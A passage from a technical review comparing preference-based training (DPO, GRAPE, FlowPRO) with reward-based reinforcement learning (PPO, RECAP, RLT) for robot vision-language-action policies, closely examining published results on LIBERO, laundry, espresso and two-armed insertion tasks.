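DPO can also let a policy adopt behaviour that is missing from its training data. Suppose the reference policy moves an object around an obstacle on the left half of the time and on the right the other half, and never lifts it over the top, while the ideal policy would go left 70% of the time and right 30%. The stored pairs include only left and right rollouts, so the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between those two probabilities. A policy that goes left 7% of the time, right 3% and over the top 90% therefore has the same loss as the ideal one. With PPO, the policy would try the route over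 the top during training and be rewarded according to whether it worked.

### What theory says about fresh data

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, develop this idea into a formal comparison for language models. They measure how well the reference policy covers another policy π by the largest ratio between their probabilities:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

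Here x is a prompt and y an answer. If π always gives an answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, C must be at least 100. The paper proves that DPO can perform arbitrarily badly unless some finite C holds for every possible policy, a condition called global coverage. The proof uses three answers, one of which the reference policy never gives, much like the route over the top. Even when DPO closely fits the rewards of the other two answers, it can assign a small probability to this one, which makes the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite.

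The paper's online method trains a reward model on the stored comparisons, then runs reinforcement learning against it with a KL penalty. Because the penalty is measured on fresh samples, it keeps the policy within a limited KL distance of the reference policy, so the method needs coverage only for policies in that region. For both methods, the bound on lost performance is proportional to C√ε, where ε is the learned reward's average squared error on the stored data. The online method can use the smaller C of its restricted region. If C rises from 2 to 100, ε must be 2,500 times smaller to give the same guarantee.

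Robot policies fit the global condition even less well than language models do. OpenVLA's command at each step has seven tokens with 256 possible values each, which allows N ≈ 7 × 10^16 commands. The reference policy must give at least one command a probability of 1/N or less, so C for all policies is at least N. This is a worst-case bound, and most of those commands are nearly identical, so a network that treats similar movements alike may do much better than the bound implies.

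Song and colleagues show that such generalisation can help DPO find good answers outside its data. In their example, the data do not include the best answer, but the model's answers share features. By learning which features distinguish better answers from worse ones, DPO can raise the probability of an answer it has never seen while lowering that of both answers in a training pair. A robot policy might similarly learn from two poor grasps that grasping nearer the object's centre is better, and then improve on both. Song and colleagues warn that without shared features, DPO may instead raise the probability of a poor answer. The lack of a side grasp in the data is therefore a serious obstacle to DPO but does not always rule it out.

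Liu and colleagues' experiment differs from the theory in two ways. Their PPO lacked the KL penalty that the proof uses to control the online method. It also received a correct reward from the simulator for every new rollout, whereas the theory's online method gets no new judgements after the initial comparisons and relies on its reward model's estimates. Each batch therefore added information about the task, which probably gave PPO a larger advantage than the theory accounts for.

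### Whether repeated collection would close the gap

An online version of DPO, which keeps collecting new preference pairs, should recover much of the lost performance if stale data caused most of DPO's trouble in the simulator. It would help less if the cause was the coarse reward or crude credit assignment.

Song and colleagues tested a partial remedy called Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). It keeps the DPO loss on the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on the model's own new answers, which need no labels. In summarisation tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, the share of summaries that GPT-4 judged better (the win rate) rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, and the KL divergence from the reference policy fell from 69 to 49. This suggests that fresh samples help even without new labels, although HyPO's win rate was still lower than the one PPO achieved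 in a comparable earlier study.

The paper leaves the analysis of freshly labelled pairs to future work, but it cites a study by Tajwar and colleagues, who concluded that combining a contrastive loss with new samples works best in practice for language models. That is encouraging for online DPO, though a language model can generate thousands of answers to the same prompt, while a robot may never return to exactly the same situation.

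GRAPE offers a little evidence from robotics. Its second and third rounds of collection raised average success in simulation by less than two points in total. This small gain does not show what PPO's continual practice would do for preference learning, because GRAPE used only five rollouts per task in each round. Three such rounds would miss a behaviour with a constant 1% probability per rollout about 86% of the time. Neither GRAPE nor Liu and colleagues gave DPO as many fresh rollouts as PPO received, so it remains uncertain how much of the gap repeated collection would close.

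### A closer result on LIBERO

Another comparison from May 2025 is less one-sided. In *VLA-RL*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA with PPO on the LIBERO benchmark and listed GRAPE's results next to their own. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each, which test spatial relationships, different objects, different goals and long sequences. The table gives success rates in percent, with 500 test attempts per suite.

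| Suite | SFT | GRAPE | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 84.7 | 87.6 | 90.2 |
| Object | 88.4 | 91.2 | 91.8 |
| Goal | 79.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Long | 53.7 | 55.8 | 59.8 |
| **Average** | **76.5** | **79.2** | **81.0** |

PPO leads DPO by 1.8 points on average, or 36 more successes in 2,000 attempts. A gap of that size could plausibly be due to chance. The two methods are tied on the Goal suite, and PPO's largest lead is on the long tasks.

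Lu and colleagues do not say whether they retrained GRAPE or took its results from elsewhere. GRAPE's average lead over SFT in their table is 2.7 points, the same as Zhang and colleagues reported when they introduced GRAPE, so Lu and colleagues may have reused those results. However, Zhang and colleagues also give the LIBERO improvement as 7.36%, while the averages in the table imply a relative improvement of 3.5%. The comparison may therefore combine results from different training and test set-ups.

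PPO also had the benefit of a reward for progress during the task. Lu and colleagues trained a vision-language model to predict this reward and added its prediction to the success reward. To create the model's training labels, they split successful rollouts wherever the gripper opened or closed noticeably, then looked within each segment for moments when the arm almost stopped. These pauses often mark the end of a small step, such as reaching a grasping position, so they labeled the actions leading up to them as positive.

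Without the progress reward, PPO's success on the Spatial suite fell from 90.2% to 85.8%, below GRAPE's 87.6% and only about a point above SFT. The difference from GRAPE is again too small to be conclusive, but it is consistent with the idea that the quality of the signal matters as much as the choice of optimizer. PPO clearly beat DPO in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where DPO had only the sparse reward, but it needed a richer reward to stay ahead of GRAPE on LIBERO, where GRAPE had its full ranking.

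PPO was sensitive to its settings in the same tests. Training the policy before the value function could make reasonable predictions reduced success to 80.0%, lower than that of the initial SFT policy. A learning rate ten times higher reduced success to 0.2%. Lowering the randomness of the policy's actions during training, from a sampling temperature of 1.5 to 1.0, reduced success by 4.4 points, although Liu and colleagues had found 1.0 suitable for their task. A poorly tuned PPO baseline could easily have lost to GRAPE, and a better-tuned DPO might have done better against PPO.

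### DPO above GRPO in CrossVLA

*CrossVLA* (Liu, 2026), a later single-author study from Tianjin University, compares several ways of adapting VLAs on LIBERO. It reports the opposite order, with the preference method, DPO, doing better than the reward-based one, GRPO, in the computing time available. For DPO, Liu made about 200 pairs of short action sequences per suite by sampling from the SFT policy and adding increasing amounts of random noise to its actions. DPO training took only 500 steps.

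GRPO was run only on the Spatial suite, where it improved on SFT by 2 percentage points. DPO with LoRA on the same suite improved on SFT by 6 points, from 72% to 78%, which is three more successes in 50 attempts. If GRPO was also tested on 50 attempts, it gained one success, and the two methods differ by two successes. The author acknowledges that the GRPO result cannot support a comparison with DPO, partly because the study barely explored the choice of reward.

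Other figures from *CrossVLA* show that 50 attempts are too few to detect small differences between policies. On the Object suite, the same DPO-trained weights succeeded 62% of the time with one random seed for the simulator and 75% on average with two others. A 4-point gap between DPO and GRPO is much smaller than this variation.

The study's larger gains for DPO also depend on a weak baseline. The best DPO version, which uses DoRA, a refinement of LoRA, raised success on the Object suite from 56% to 76%. OpenVLA's developers had reported 88.4% for SFT alone on that suite. The author attributes the low baseline to sampling actions according to their probabilities without the calibrated settings of the original paper. Some of DPO's improvement may therefore come from making the policy's random choices more consistent, which better sampling settings could have done without training.

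Liu's *CrossVLA* also applied DPO to π0.5, a flow-matching VLA, using an error-based substitute for the log-probability. The paper reports an average gain of 1.15 points over the SFT model's published success rates. But when the author tested that SFT model, it scored 100%, 98%, 100% and 94% on the four LIBERO suites, the same as after DPO. The result shows that DPO training on a flow-matching policy can be stable, but it provides no evidence of improvement. LIBERO leaves little room to measure improvement because the baseline is already close to perfect.

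### On-policy training for flow-matching policies

More recent work extends on-policy training to flow-matching VLAs, which do not output the action probabilities that PPO and GRPO need. *Z-1* (2026) trains one with GRPO, starting from SFT and without a KL penalty. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains π0.5 on LIBERO with PPO. Both use a method called Flow-SDE.

Flow-SDE adds a controlled amount of random noise at each step as the network turns its initial noise into a movement. Each step is then a random draw from a known distribution, so its probability is easy to calculate. The log-probabilities of the steps add up to the log-probability of the network's path to that movement. PPO or GRPO can compare the path's log-probability before and after an update, without adding up the probabilities of every other path that might have led to the same movement.

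The method requires a record of the path, which the policy can save during its own rollouts. Human demonstrations and corrections don't include this record. This matters little in a simulator, where the policy can produce all the training data, but it matters more on a physical robot, where some of the most useful data comes from people.

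## π*0.6: learning from success labels on real robots

In November 2025, the US start-up Physical Intelligence published π∗0.6, a flow-matching VLA trained on its own attempts on physical robots and on people's demonstrations and corrections. Its training method, RECAP, uses rewards but does not continually need new rollouts, as PPO does. Amin and colleagues collect several hundred rollouts of a task, then retrain the policy on all the data stored so far. They do this once or twice per task. A person labels each rollout a success or a failure, and the reward combines that label with a penalty for time taken.

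### From one label to a mark on every action

If T is the last step of a rollout, the reward at step t is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } t=T \text{ and the rollout succeeded}\\ -C_{\mathrm{fail}} & \text{if } t=T \text{ and it failed}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The robot carries out 50 commands a second, so a success after 100 seconds earns about −5,000 and a success after 150 seconds about −7,500. C_fail is a constant large enough to give failed rollouts a low score. The reward has no term for progress, smoothness or care, and it doesn't need cost functions like GRAPE's.

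It is hard to tell from a single label which of the 9,000 steps in a three-minute rollout helped. Like PPO, RECAP therefore relies on a value function, a separate network that takes the camera images and the instruction as input. If the rollout is on course to succeed, the predicted value is minus the number of steps remaining. The team trains the network to predict the reward that followed each moment in the stored rollouts, so its predictions reflect average results across all the data sources, including human operators and earlier policies. Because tasks differ greatly in length, the team scales the values to between −1 and 0 for each task.

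RECAP calculates each action's advantage much as PPO does, looking 50 steps (one second) ahead. It marks the action as positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold, and negative otherwise. The team set the threshold separately for each task, usually so that about 40% of the new rollout data counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, demonstrations had already produced a reliable but slow policy, so the team raised the threshold until about 10% of the data was positive.

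In this example with invented numbers, a robot making espresso reaches for the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee. A failure counts as 10,000 steps. From this point, 20% of attempts fail and the rest need 4,000 more steps, so the predicted value is −(0.8 × 4,000 + 0.2 × 10,000) = −5,200. The table shows three ways the next second might go, with a threshold of 100.

| What happens | Failure risk afterwards | Steps left if it succeeds | New value | Advantage | Mark |
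|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps the handle straight | 10% | 3,900 | −4,510 | +640 | Positive |
| Keeps approaching at the usual pace | 20% | 3,950 | −5,160 | −10 | Negative |
| Grasps the handle at a bad angle | 40% | 4,200 | −6,520 | −1,370 | Negative |

For the straight grasp, the second's reward of −50 plus the new value of −4,510, minus the old value of −5,200, gives an advantage of 640. The ordinary approach gets a negative mark even though nothing went wrong, because its advantage did not exceed the threshold. The bad grasp gets a negative mark long before the robot tries to fit the portafilter into the machine. In a post that accompanied the paper, Amin and colleagues use this mistake to explain why a value function is necessary. The robot struggles with the insertion, but the error was in the grasp. The value function can detect this error only if enough stored rollouts contain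 bad grasps followed by failures.

Marking actions one by one also avoids a weakness of TPO, which penalises every action in a losing rollout. RECAP can mark a good grasp as positive even if the robot later spills the coffee. But the mark discards the size of the advantage, so an action with an advantage of +101 counts the same as one with +640.

The penalty for failure, C_fail, determines how much speed the policy should give up for reliability. In the example, one extra percentage point of failure risk lowers the expected reward as much as 60 extra steps, or 1.2 seconds. A movement that adds one percentage point of risk but saves two seconds would therefore raise the expected reward. A larger C_fail would make the policy more cautious, so even this simple reward requires someone to decide how much a failure matters.

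### How the policy uses the mark

During training, the policy receives the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" along with the images and the instruction, and learns by ordinary imitation to reproduce the action that goes with that text. When the robot is working, the text is always "Advantage: positive". RECAP doesn't compare the probability of an action before and after an update, so it works with the usual flow-matching loss and with actions from any source.

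A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why this improves the policy. Suppose 30% of the stored grasps are straight and 70% are tilted, and 80% of the straight ones but only 10% of the tilted ones are marked positive. Then 24% + 7% = 31% of all grasps are marked positive, and 24/31, or 77%, of those are straight. A policy that imitates only those grasps would therefore grasp straight 77% of the time instead of 30%.

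The team can sharpen this preference further without retraining. Write I for a positive mark, o for what the robot observes and a for an action. The improved policy is

$$\hat{\pi}(a\mid o)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid o)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid I,o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid o)}\right)^{k}$$

With k = 1, the formula gives the policy conditioned on a positive mark. With k = 2, the straight grasp in the example rises to 96%. The formula uses the policy's behaviour both with and without the mark, so the team omitted the mark from 30% of the training data. They set k between 1.5 and 2.5 in some cases, but found that high values can make the robot move too aggressively, so they relied mainly on the threshold.

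This formula closely resembles the solution to the shared objective, which also reweights a reference policy. Here the weight is the probability that an action counts as an improvement, and the reference policy is the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data. In theory, the resulting policy is at least as good as that mixture if the advantages are accurate and the network has learned both versions of the policy well.

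RECAP exempts human corrections from the calculation. An operator can take over when the robot is about to make a serious mistake, and RECAP marks everything the operator does as positive. This assumes that experts always correct well, although the team acknowledges that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. Corrections also do little to make a policy faster. The T-shirt policy became difficult to correct once it was nearly as fast as the people who had recorded its demonstrations.

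### Results on laundry, espresso and boxes

The test robot had two arms and three cameras. One laundry task covered T-shirts and shorts, and another covered eleven kinds of clothing. For the second task, the team measured performance on button-up shirts, one of the hardest kinds. The espresso task ran from picking up the portafilter to serving a double shot. In a factory, the robot had to fold a flat cardboard sheet into a box, label it and place it in a crate. The table shows how much robot experience each policy was trained on after SFT.

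| Task | Time limit | Autonomous rollouts | Rollouts with interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two iterations | None |
| Diverse laundry | 500 s | 450 | 287 |
| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 in one iteration | 429 in one iteration |
| Box assembly | 600 s | 600 in each of two iterations | 360 in each of two iterations |

Four robots together collected the 300 T-shirt rollouts. An appendix calls the 600 box rollouts demonstrations, but the main text describes them as autonomous trials.

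The team compared each final policy with the version that had received only SFT on the task. Throughput, the number of successes per hour, more than doubled on diverse laundry and espresso, and failures fell by about half. Success rates were at least 90% on every task except diverse laundry. The company also ran the espresso policy for 13 hours straight and used the box policy to assemble real packaging.

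Throughput depends on both success rate and speed, so doubling it does not mean the robot became twice as reliable. If failures fell from 30% to 15%, for example, the higher success rate would raise throughput by only 21%. Doubling throughput would also require each attempt to take about 40% less time. The size of the reliability gain for espresso is unclear. The company claims in its post that the success rate more than doubled too. With a final rate above 90%, failures would have fallen from more than half of attempts to less than a tenth, a much larger drop than the paper's summary suggests.

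The second iteration mattered more for the box task than for T-shirt folding. T-shirt folding exceeded 90% success after one iteration, and its throughput rose by 50% over two iterations. Box throughput fell after the first iteration, then reached twice its starting level after the second. Most remaining box failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence for learning from labels, because that policy received no corrections. There, the reward mainly made an already reliable policy faster. About half of the espresso rollouts included an intervention, and the team did not train a policy that only imitated those corrections, so some of the espresso gain may come from better demonstrations of how to recover, which SFT could also have used.

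### Why PPO struggled with the same data

Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with two other reinforcement learning methods on T-shirts and shorts, using the same stored data for all three. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates recorded actions, giving each a weight that grows exponentially with its advantage. The other method was a version of PPO that estimated action probabilities from the flow-matching error. Both had far lower throughput than RECAP and struggled to improve on the SFT policy. AWR achieved a reasonable success rate but produced a much slower policy.

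AWR largely ignores poor actions. If the weight is e^(A/β), an action whose advantage is 3β lower than another's gets about 5% of the other's weight. RECAP trains on both actions at full weight but labels them differently. The team argues that this makes better use of failed attempts.

PPO has a more basic problem with stored data. The team could not collect new robot data every few updates, so PPO kept limiting policy changes relative to old behaviour. Training was stable only with a tight limit of 0.01. If this works like the ε in PPO's usual formula, the objective stops rewarding increases in a good action's probability once it rises from 10% to 10.1%. With a hundred fresh batches and the same limit each time, the probability could reach 27%. Loosening the limit is risky because the stored advantages describe how actions turned out under the old policies, and the new policy may act differently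 afterwards.

This comparison is strong evidence against using PPO on a fixed robot dataset, at least for this task. It is much weaker evidence against PPO in general, because Liu and colleagues trained PPO on fresh simulated rollouts throughout. Amin and colleagues believe the shared data slightly favoured PPO and AWR, since RECAP's policies had collected better rollouts than those methods would have. But neither method could use rollouts from its own policy to correct that policy's mistakes. The comparison also omitted preference optimization, although the paper cites GRAPE.

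### The collar test

A final experiment tested whether RECAP could change how a robot does a task. The robot had to fold one orange T-shirt, which always started flat on the table in a position from which the SFT policy often misfolded it. A stricter success criterion required the collar to be centred and facing up within the 200-second limit. After two iterations of 600 rollouts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time and worked quickly.

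The only change to the reward was the definition of success. A tidy fold with the collar facing down, which could pass under a looser rule, received the failure penalty under the strict one. The value function could then learn to predict a low value when the shirt was heading for that result, and the movements that led there would be marked negative. Nobody had to write a formula for the collar's position or compare one folded shirt with another.

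This result is direct evidence against the claim that policies can learn style only from comparisons. The direction a collar faces is a matter of style, since the shirt is folded either way, and the policy learned it from success labels once someone had stated the rule. The SFT policy probably made this easier by getting the collar right some of the time. RECAP explores very little on its own and relies on random variation in the policy and on human interventions, so if the collar had never faced up, the labels would have had nothing to reinforce.

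The paper is inconsistent about whether people also showed the robot what to do. According to the main text, the policy learned without interventions or additional demonstrations, but an appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous rollouts and 658 with corrections for this experiment. The team may have collected the corrections without using them for the reported result. If they did use them, the policy trained on many operator demonstrations of the right fold, all of which RECAP marked as positive, so part of the 97% would be due to imitation.

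The test was also easy to judge. It used one shirt and one starting position, and a person can check the collar at a glance when the robot has finished. The test does not address preferences that are harder to label. Gentle handling concerns the whole movement, and a neater fold has no obvious pass mark, so a person may find it easier to choose between two folded shirts than to define neatness.

### Human judgement in the success label

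The success labels in π∗0.6 involve more human judgement than the reward formula suggests. Raters judged each rollout on several measures of quality, and the team combined their answers into one success label. The paper describes this procedure for its test results, but in the T-shirt task the test rollouts also became training data, so the same judgements probably supplied the reward there.

People can therefore judge behaviour in both approaches. They decide which of two rollouts is better to create a preference pair, whereas for RECAP they decide whether a single rollout is good enough. RECAP's absolute judgements are convenient on a real robot because each rollout can be judged without a second one that began from the same situation. The judgements also have to stay consistent, since a rater who becomes stricter over time changes the reward.

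Merging the measures into one label loses information. In an invented example, raters pass a shirt only if its sleeves are flat, its edges are square and it is on the pile. A shirt with one crooked edge then gets the same label as a shirt on the floor. Two shirts that pass also get the same label, even if every user would prefer one of them. Among passing shirts, the reward depends only on time, so a slightly worse fold that takes five seconds less earns more reward. A comparison between the two shirts or a finer absolute score could record the difference in quality.

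### Reinforcement learning at Physical Intelligence since π∗0.6

Physical Intelligence lists one new reinforcement learning method, RLT, among its publications since then. *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) introduced it in March. RECAP retrains the whole model to improve a long task, while RLT trains only on the most delicate stage, such as lining up a screwdriver with a screw.

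Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, describe how it works. They freeze the VLA and compress its internal representation of the scene into a short list of numbers. A small network called the actor takes these numbers and the VLA's proposed movement, and outputs an adjusted movement. A second network, the critic, predicts the reward that would follow. The actor tries to maximise

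$$Q(x,a)-\beta\,\lVert a-\tilde{a}\rVert^{2}$$

where Q is the critic's prediction, x the state, a the actor's movement and ã the VLA's proposal. The second term keeps the actor close to the VLA, much as the KL penalty in the shared objective keeps a policy close to its reference. Removing it caused the largest single drop in performance in the team's ablations.

RLT updates the two small networks while the robot practises. It also reuses stored experience, including human corrections, because the critic can learn from an action regardless of which policy chose it. So although stored data hampered PPO, it does not hamper every reinforcement learning method. People still label each attempt as a success or failure and decide when RLT should take over from the VLA.

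Each of four tasks took 400 to 1,000 attempts, or 15 minutes to five hours of robot data, excluding resets and other overhead. On the delicate stage of the screw task, success rose from 20% to 65%. Half of the trained policy's attempts to plug in an Ethernet cable were faster than any of the human demonstrations. The VLA had often approached the port, backed away and tried again. RLT learned to press the connector in and wiggle it slightly, which no demonstration had shown. The reward thus led to a technique that nobody had asked for. It suited the goal of quick insertion, but the success label did not record whether a user would want the connector handled that way.

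The company's next general model, described in *π0.7* (2026), uses human ratings to apply RECAP's idea of labelling poor data instead of discarding it. Annotators rate each rollout's quality from 1 to 5 and mark segments that contain mistakes. The model receives these labels and the rollout's length during training, and an operator can later request high quality, high speed and no mistakes. People again judge each rollout on its own, but the five-point scale can distinguish two successes that would get the same pass-or-fail label.

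The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports the company's claim that a single π0.7 model matches the specialised π∗0.6 policies on laundry, espresso and boxes. The earlier reinforcement learning was not necessarily redundant, because π0.7's training data includes rollouts from previous models, and π0.7 may have inherited some of what they learned through it.

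Physical Intelligence's customers may still do most of their adaptation by imitation. In October, the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets other companies train its models for their own robots. In the cycle it describes, developers record demonstrations, fine-tune a model on them, test the robot, and use its failures to decide what to record next.

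## FlowPRO: both signals on the same robot

Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with other reinforcement learning methods but not with preference optimization. In June 2026, Wu and colleagues at Tencent and Tsinghua University tested both approaches in one experiment. Their FlowPRO is a preference method for flow-matching VLAs. They compared it with TPO, a version of RECAP, and imitation of human corrections, using the same starting policies and a single two-armed robot.

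FlowPRO had the highest success rate on every task. However, the team's version of RECAP learned from the same human corrections as FlowPRO and had no reward, so the experiment provides less evidence about rewards than readers might expect from its list of methods.

### Rewinding and correcting

The two behaviours in a preference pair should start from the same situation, which is hard to arrange on a physical robot. To collect such pairs, FlowPRO has an operator watch the policy and stop it when it makes a mistake or does something dangerous. The robot then moves its arms back to where they were just before the mistake began, and the system stores the abandoned segment as the worse behaviour.

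The arms can return to their earlier position by themselves, but the operator has to put back any objects that moved, such as a fallen pen cap. To guide this, the operator's virtual-reality headset shows the camera image from the earlier moment. The operator then steers the arms through the right movement, which the system stores as the better behaviour.

Because the operator chooses how far to rewind, the pair covers only the part of the rollout that went wrong. If the robot picks up two bottles properly and jams the second one in its slot, the pair can start after both grasps and exclude them. If a bad grasp caused the jam, the operator can rewind to the grasp. RECAP needs a value function trained on hundreds of rollouts to trace a failure back to its cause.

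The team began with 298 to 773 demonstrations per task for SFT, then ran three rounds of correction and retraining. Each round added 30 to 89 pairs, for a total of 90 on the USB task and 161 on the pen-cap task. In a survey, roughly 80% or more of the operators agreed that the system was physically effortless, easy to learn and quick to trigger, but only about 56% agreed that resetting between trials was quick.

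### A better action for each failed state

The policy outputs movement in one-second chunks of 50 steps. To compare actions state by state, FlowPRO needs a better and a worse chunk from the same state. Both exist for the state the operator rewound to, but the two paths separate after that. Nobody demonstrated what to do from the later states on the failed path, so the software constructs the better chunk for those states.

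Suppose the plug is drifting to the left of the socket on the failed path. The software finds the nearest point on the corrected path, judged by the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and takes the next second of movement from there, which is 50 steps. It then draws a smooth curve from the drifting plug to where the correction is after 35 steps, and copies the correction for the remaining 15. The result is the better chunk, and what the policy actually did next is the worse one.

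One correction yields many such comparisons. A three-second failed segment has 150 steps. The software does not start a pair in the last second, where a full chunk would not fit and collisions are most likely, so about 100 states remain. Their chunks overlap heavily, so they carry much less information than 100 separate corrections would.

The robot never tried any of these constructed movements, and the operator never judged them, so a curve could pass through the wall of the socket. Wu and colleagues argue that this matters little because the curves are short, typically a few millimetres to a centimetre, and the trained policy turns back before it reaches the risky states. They saw no failures that they could trace to the constructed movements. The assumption may be less likely to hold in a task where the robot has to go around an obstacle to get back.

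### Contrast, anchor and imitation

FlowPRO scores an action by how much better the current policy reproduces it than the reference policy does. If ℓ is the flow-matching error on an action a, the score is

$$r(a)=\frac{\beta}{2}\big[\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)-\ell_{\theta}(a)\big]$$

with β = 3.5. Writing r_w and r_l for the scores of the better and worse action, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac{1}{3}\big[-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)+A(r_w)+A(r_l)\big]+\ell_{\theta}(a_w)$$

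$$A(r)=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(r)+\log\sigma(-r)\big]$$

The first term is the DPO contrast, adapted to flow matching. The function A is the anchor, which comes from Proximalized Preference Optimization, a language-model method. It is smallest at r = 0, where the policy reproduces the action exactly as well as the reference policy does. When r is far from zero in either direction, A grows by about half a point for each further point of r. The last term is ordinary imitation of the better action.

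The anchor is there because the contrast term alone can reward a policy for getting worse. Errors can't fall below zero, so r_w has a ceiling, but they can grow without limit, so r_l has no floor. The easiest way to widen the gap is therefore to increase the error on the rejected action, even if the error on the preferred action rises too. For example, the contrast term is 0.007 when r_w = −100 and r_l = −105, but 0.20 when r_w = 0.76 and r_l = −0.76. Plain DPO minimizes this term, so it favours the first policy, which has become very bad at both actions.

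Adding the two anchor terms reverses the order of the two policies. The bracket in the loss is now about 102.5 for the first policy and 1.7 for the second. The bracket is smallest at scores of 0.76 and −0.76, so the contrast and the anchor together favor a limited change.

For the corrections themselves and the original demonstrations, FlowPRO uses the same action as both the better and the worse one. The contrast then has no effect on training, and the policy imitates the action while the anchor slows that imitation. The reference policy is the policy from the previous round, so the anchor limits how far the policy moves in one round but not over all three.

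### Results on four two-armed tasks

All four tasks need both arms. In the packing task, the robot inserts two cosmetic containers into a holder. In the pen-cap task, one arm holds a pen in mid-air while the other presses a cap onto it. In the USB task, one arm holds up a power strip and the other plugs in a small lamp, with almost no clearance. The longest task is to unzip a soft pencil case, put a pen in and zip it up again.

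The team compared FlowPRO with two forms of imitation. DAgger (dataset aggregation) adds the corrections to the demonstrations and retrains on everything. DAgger-Buffered uses the same corrections but samples them more often, in the same proportions as FlowPRO. In the first round, each training batch is 80% new corrections and 20% demonstrations. In later rounds, the split is 70% new corrections, 15% earlier corrections and 15% demonstrations.

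The table gives the success rate and average completion time after three rounds, starting from π0.5.

| Method | Packing | Pen cap | USB | Pencil case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowPRO | 99%, 17 s | 99%, 23 s | 95%, 24 s | 93%, 38 s |
| RECAP-style baseline | 92%, 23 s | 94%, 27 s | 93%, 26 s | 88%, 43 s |
| TPO | 95%, 24 s | 93%, 26 s | 91%, 27 s | 90%, 45 s |
| DAgger-Buffered | 93%, 28 s | 92%, 28 s | 89%, 25 s | 87%, 55 s |
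| DAgger | 86%, 30 s | 86%, 31 s | 82%, 28 s | 85%, 57 s |

FlowPRO also came first on every task when training started from π0, an older model, with success rates of 99%, 98%, 92% and 93%.

According to the main text, the team trained each method with three random seeds and tested each policy in 100 attempts, for a total of 300 attempts per entry. According to an appendix, each entry covers only 100 attempts, pooled over the seeds. The reported spread between seeds, mostly 1 to 3 points, fits 300 attempts better, because with 33 attempts per seed and a 90% success rate, chance alone would typically produce a spread of about 5 points.

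If there were 300 attempts per entry, FlowPRO's 7-point lead over the RECAP-style baseline on packing is well beyond chance, but its 2-point lead on USB is not. In the team's pooled test, which covers both base policies and uses the smaller count, FlowPRO's odds of success were 2.24 times the baseline's (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.47). FlowPRO was probably better overall in this experiment, though not by a large margin on every task.

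Nearly half of FlowPRO's lead over DAgger comes from showing the corrections more often, as DAgger-Buffered also does, rather than from preferences. Averaged over the four tasks, DAgger reached 84.8%, DAgger-Buffered 90.3% and FlowPRO 96.5%.

FlowPRO was also faster, averaging 25.5 seconds against 34 for DAgger-Buffered, even though its loss has no term for time. It may have spent less time on missed grasps and repeated insertions.

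TPO did much better here than in Liu and colleagues' simulator. Its pairs were short and shared a starting point, and Wu and colleagues trained it with FlowPRO's anchor and imitation term instead of GRAPE's original loss. It still finished 3 to 7 points behind FlowPRO. The team attributes this gap to scoring a whole segment at once and to memory limits that forced them to train on only some of its states. Since TPO beat DAgger-Buffered by only 2 points on average, most of its success may have come from imitating the corrections.

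Tencent has also built FlowPRO into its own robot model, described in *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026). This shows the method can work with another base policy, but it isn't an independent replication because it comes from the same laboratory.

### What the comparison adds

In a further experiment, the team removed parts of the loss one at a time. They ran it only on the packing task, after a single round of corrections, with 100 attempts at familiar object positions and 100 in regions the SFT demonstrations never covered.

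| Loss | Familiar positions | Unfamiliar positions |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast, anchor and imitation (FlowPRO) | 94% | 91% |
| Contrast and anchor | 88% | 81% |
| Imitation alone | 90% | 75% |
| Contrast and imitation (DPO plus imitation) | 87% | 70% |
| Contrast alone (plain DPO) | 13% | 5% |

Imitation alone came within 4 points of the full loss at familiar positions, a gap that chance could explain, but fell 16 points behind at unfamiliar ones. According to the published formulas, imitation alone still trained on the constructed recovery movements, so the full loss did not do better just because it had more good examples. Wu and colleagues attribute its advantage to the contrast, which pushes the policy away from nearby mistakes, whereas imitation never teaches it what to avoid.

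That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the full loss adds both the contrast and the anchor to imitation. Contrast without the anchor did slightly worse than imitation alone, by 3 and 5 points. The team did not test imitation with the anchor but no contrast. The anchor would keep the policy closer to its starting point, which might help at unfamiliar positions even without any bad examples. The 16 points could come from the anchor itself, or from the contrast, which may help only when combined with the anchor.

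Plain DPO's collapse is easier to interpret. During training, its score for the preferred action fell to around −100, though it stayed above the score for the rejected one. With β = 3.5, a score of −100 means the squared error on the preferred action had risen by about 57. This flaw, which Diffusion-SDPO described in image generation, reduced plain DPO's success rate on the robot to 13%.

Adding imitation kept the preferred action's score high, but the rejected action's score still fell without limit. The two actions often differ by only a few millimetres, so large errors on one could easily spread to the other.

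This makes it risky to judge preference optimization by how plain DPO performs on a flow-matching policy. The same preference pairs led to 13% or 94% success on the same task, depending on the rest of the loss.

### How close the baseline is to RECAP

Wu and colleagues call their RECAP-style baseline PI0.6*, but they implemented it themselves on π0 and π0.5 rather than using Physical Intelligence's model. As in RECAP, the policy trains with each action marked positive or negative, and is always given the positive mark when it runs. They left out RECAP's value function, success labels and time penalty.

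The marks come from the correction data. Every action in a demonstration or a human correction counts as positive, and every action in an abandoned segment counts as negative. The baseline therefore uses no reward. It tests whether a policy learns better from good and bad examples when they are marked in its input or when they are contrasted in its loss.

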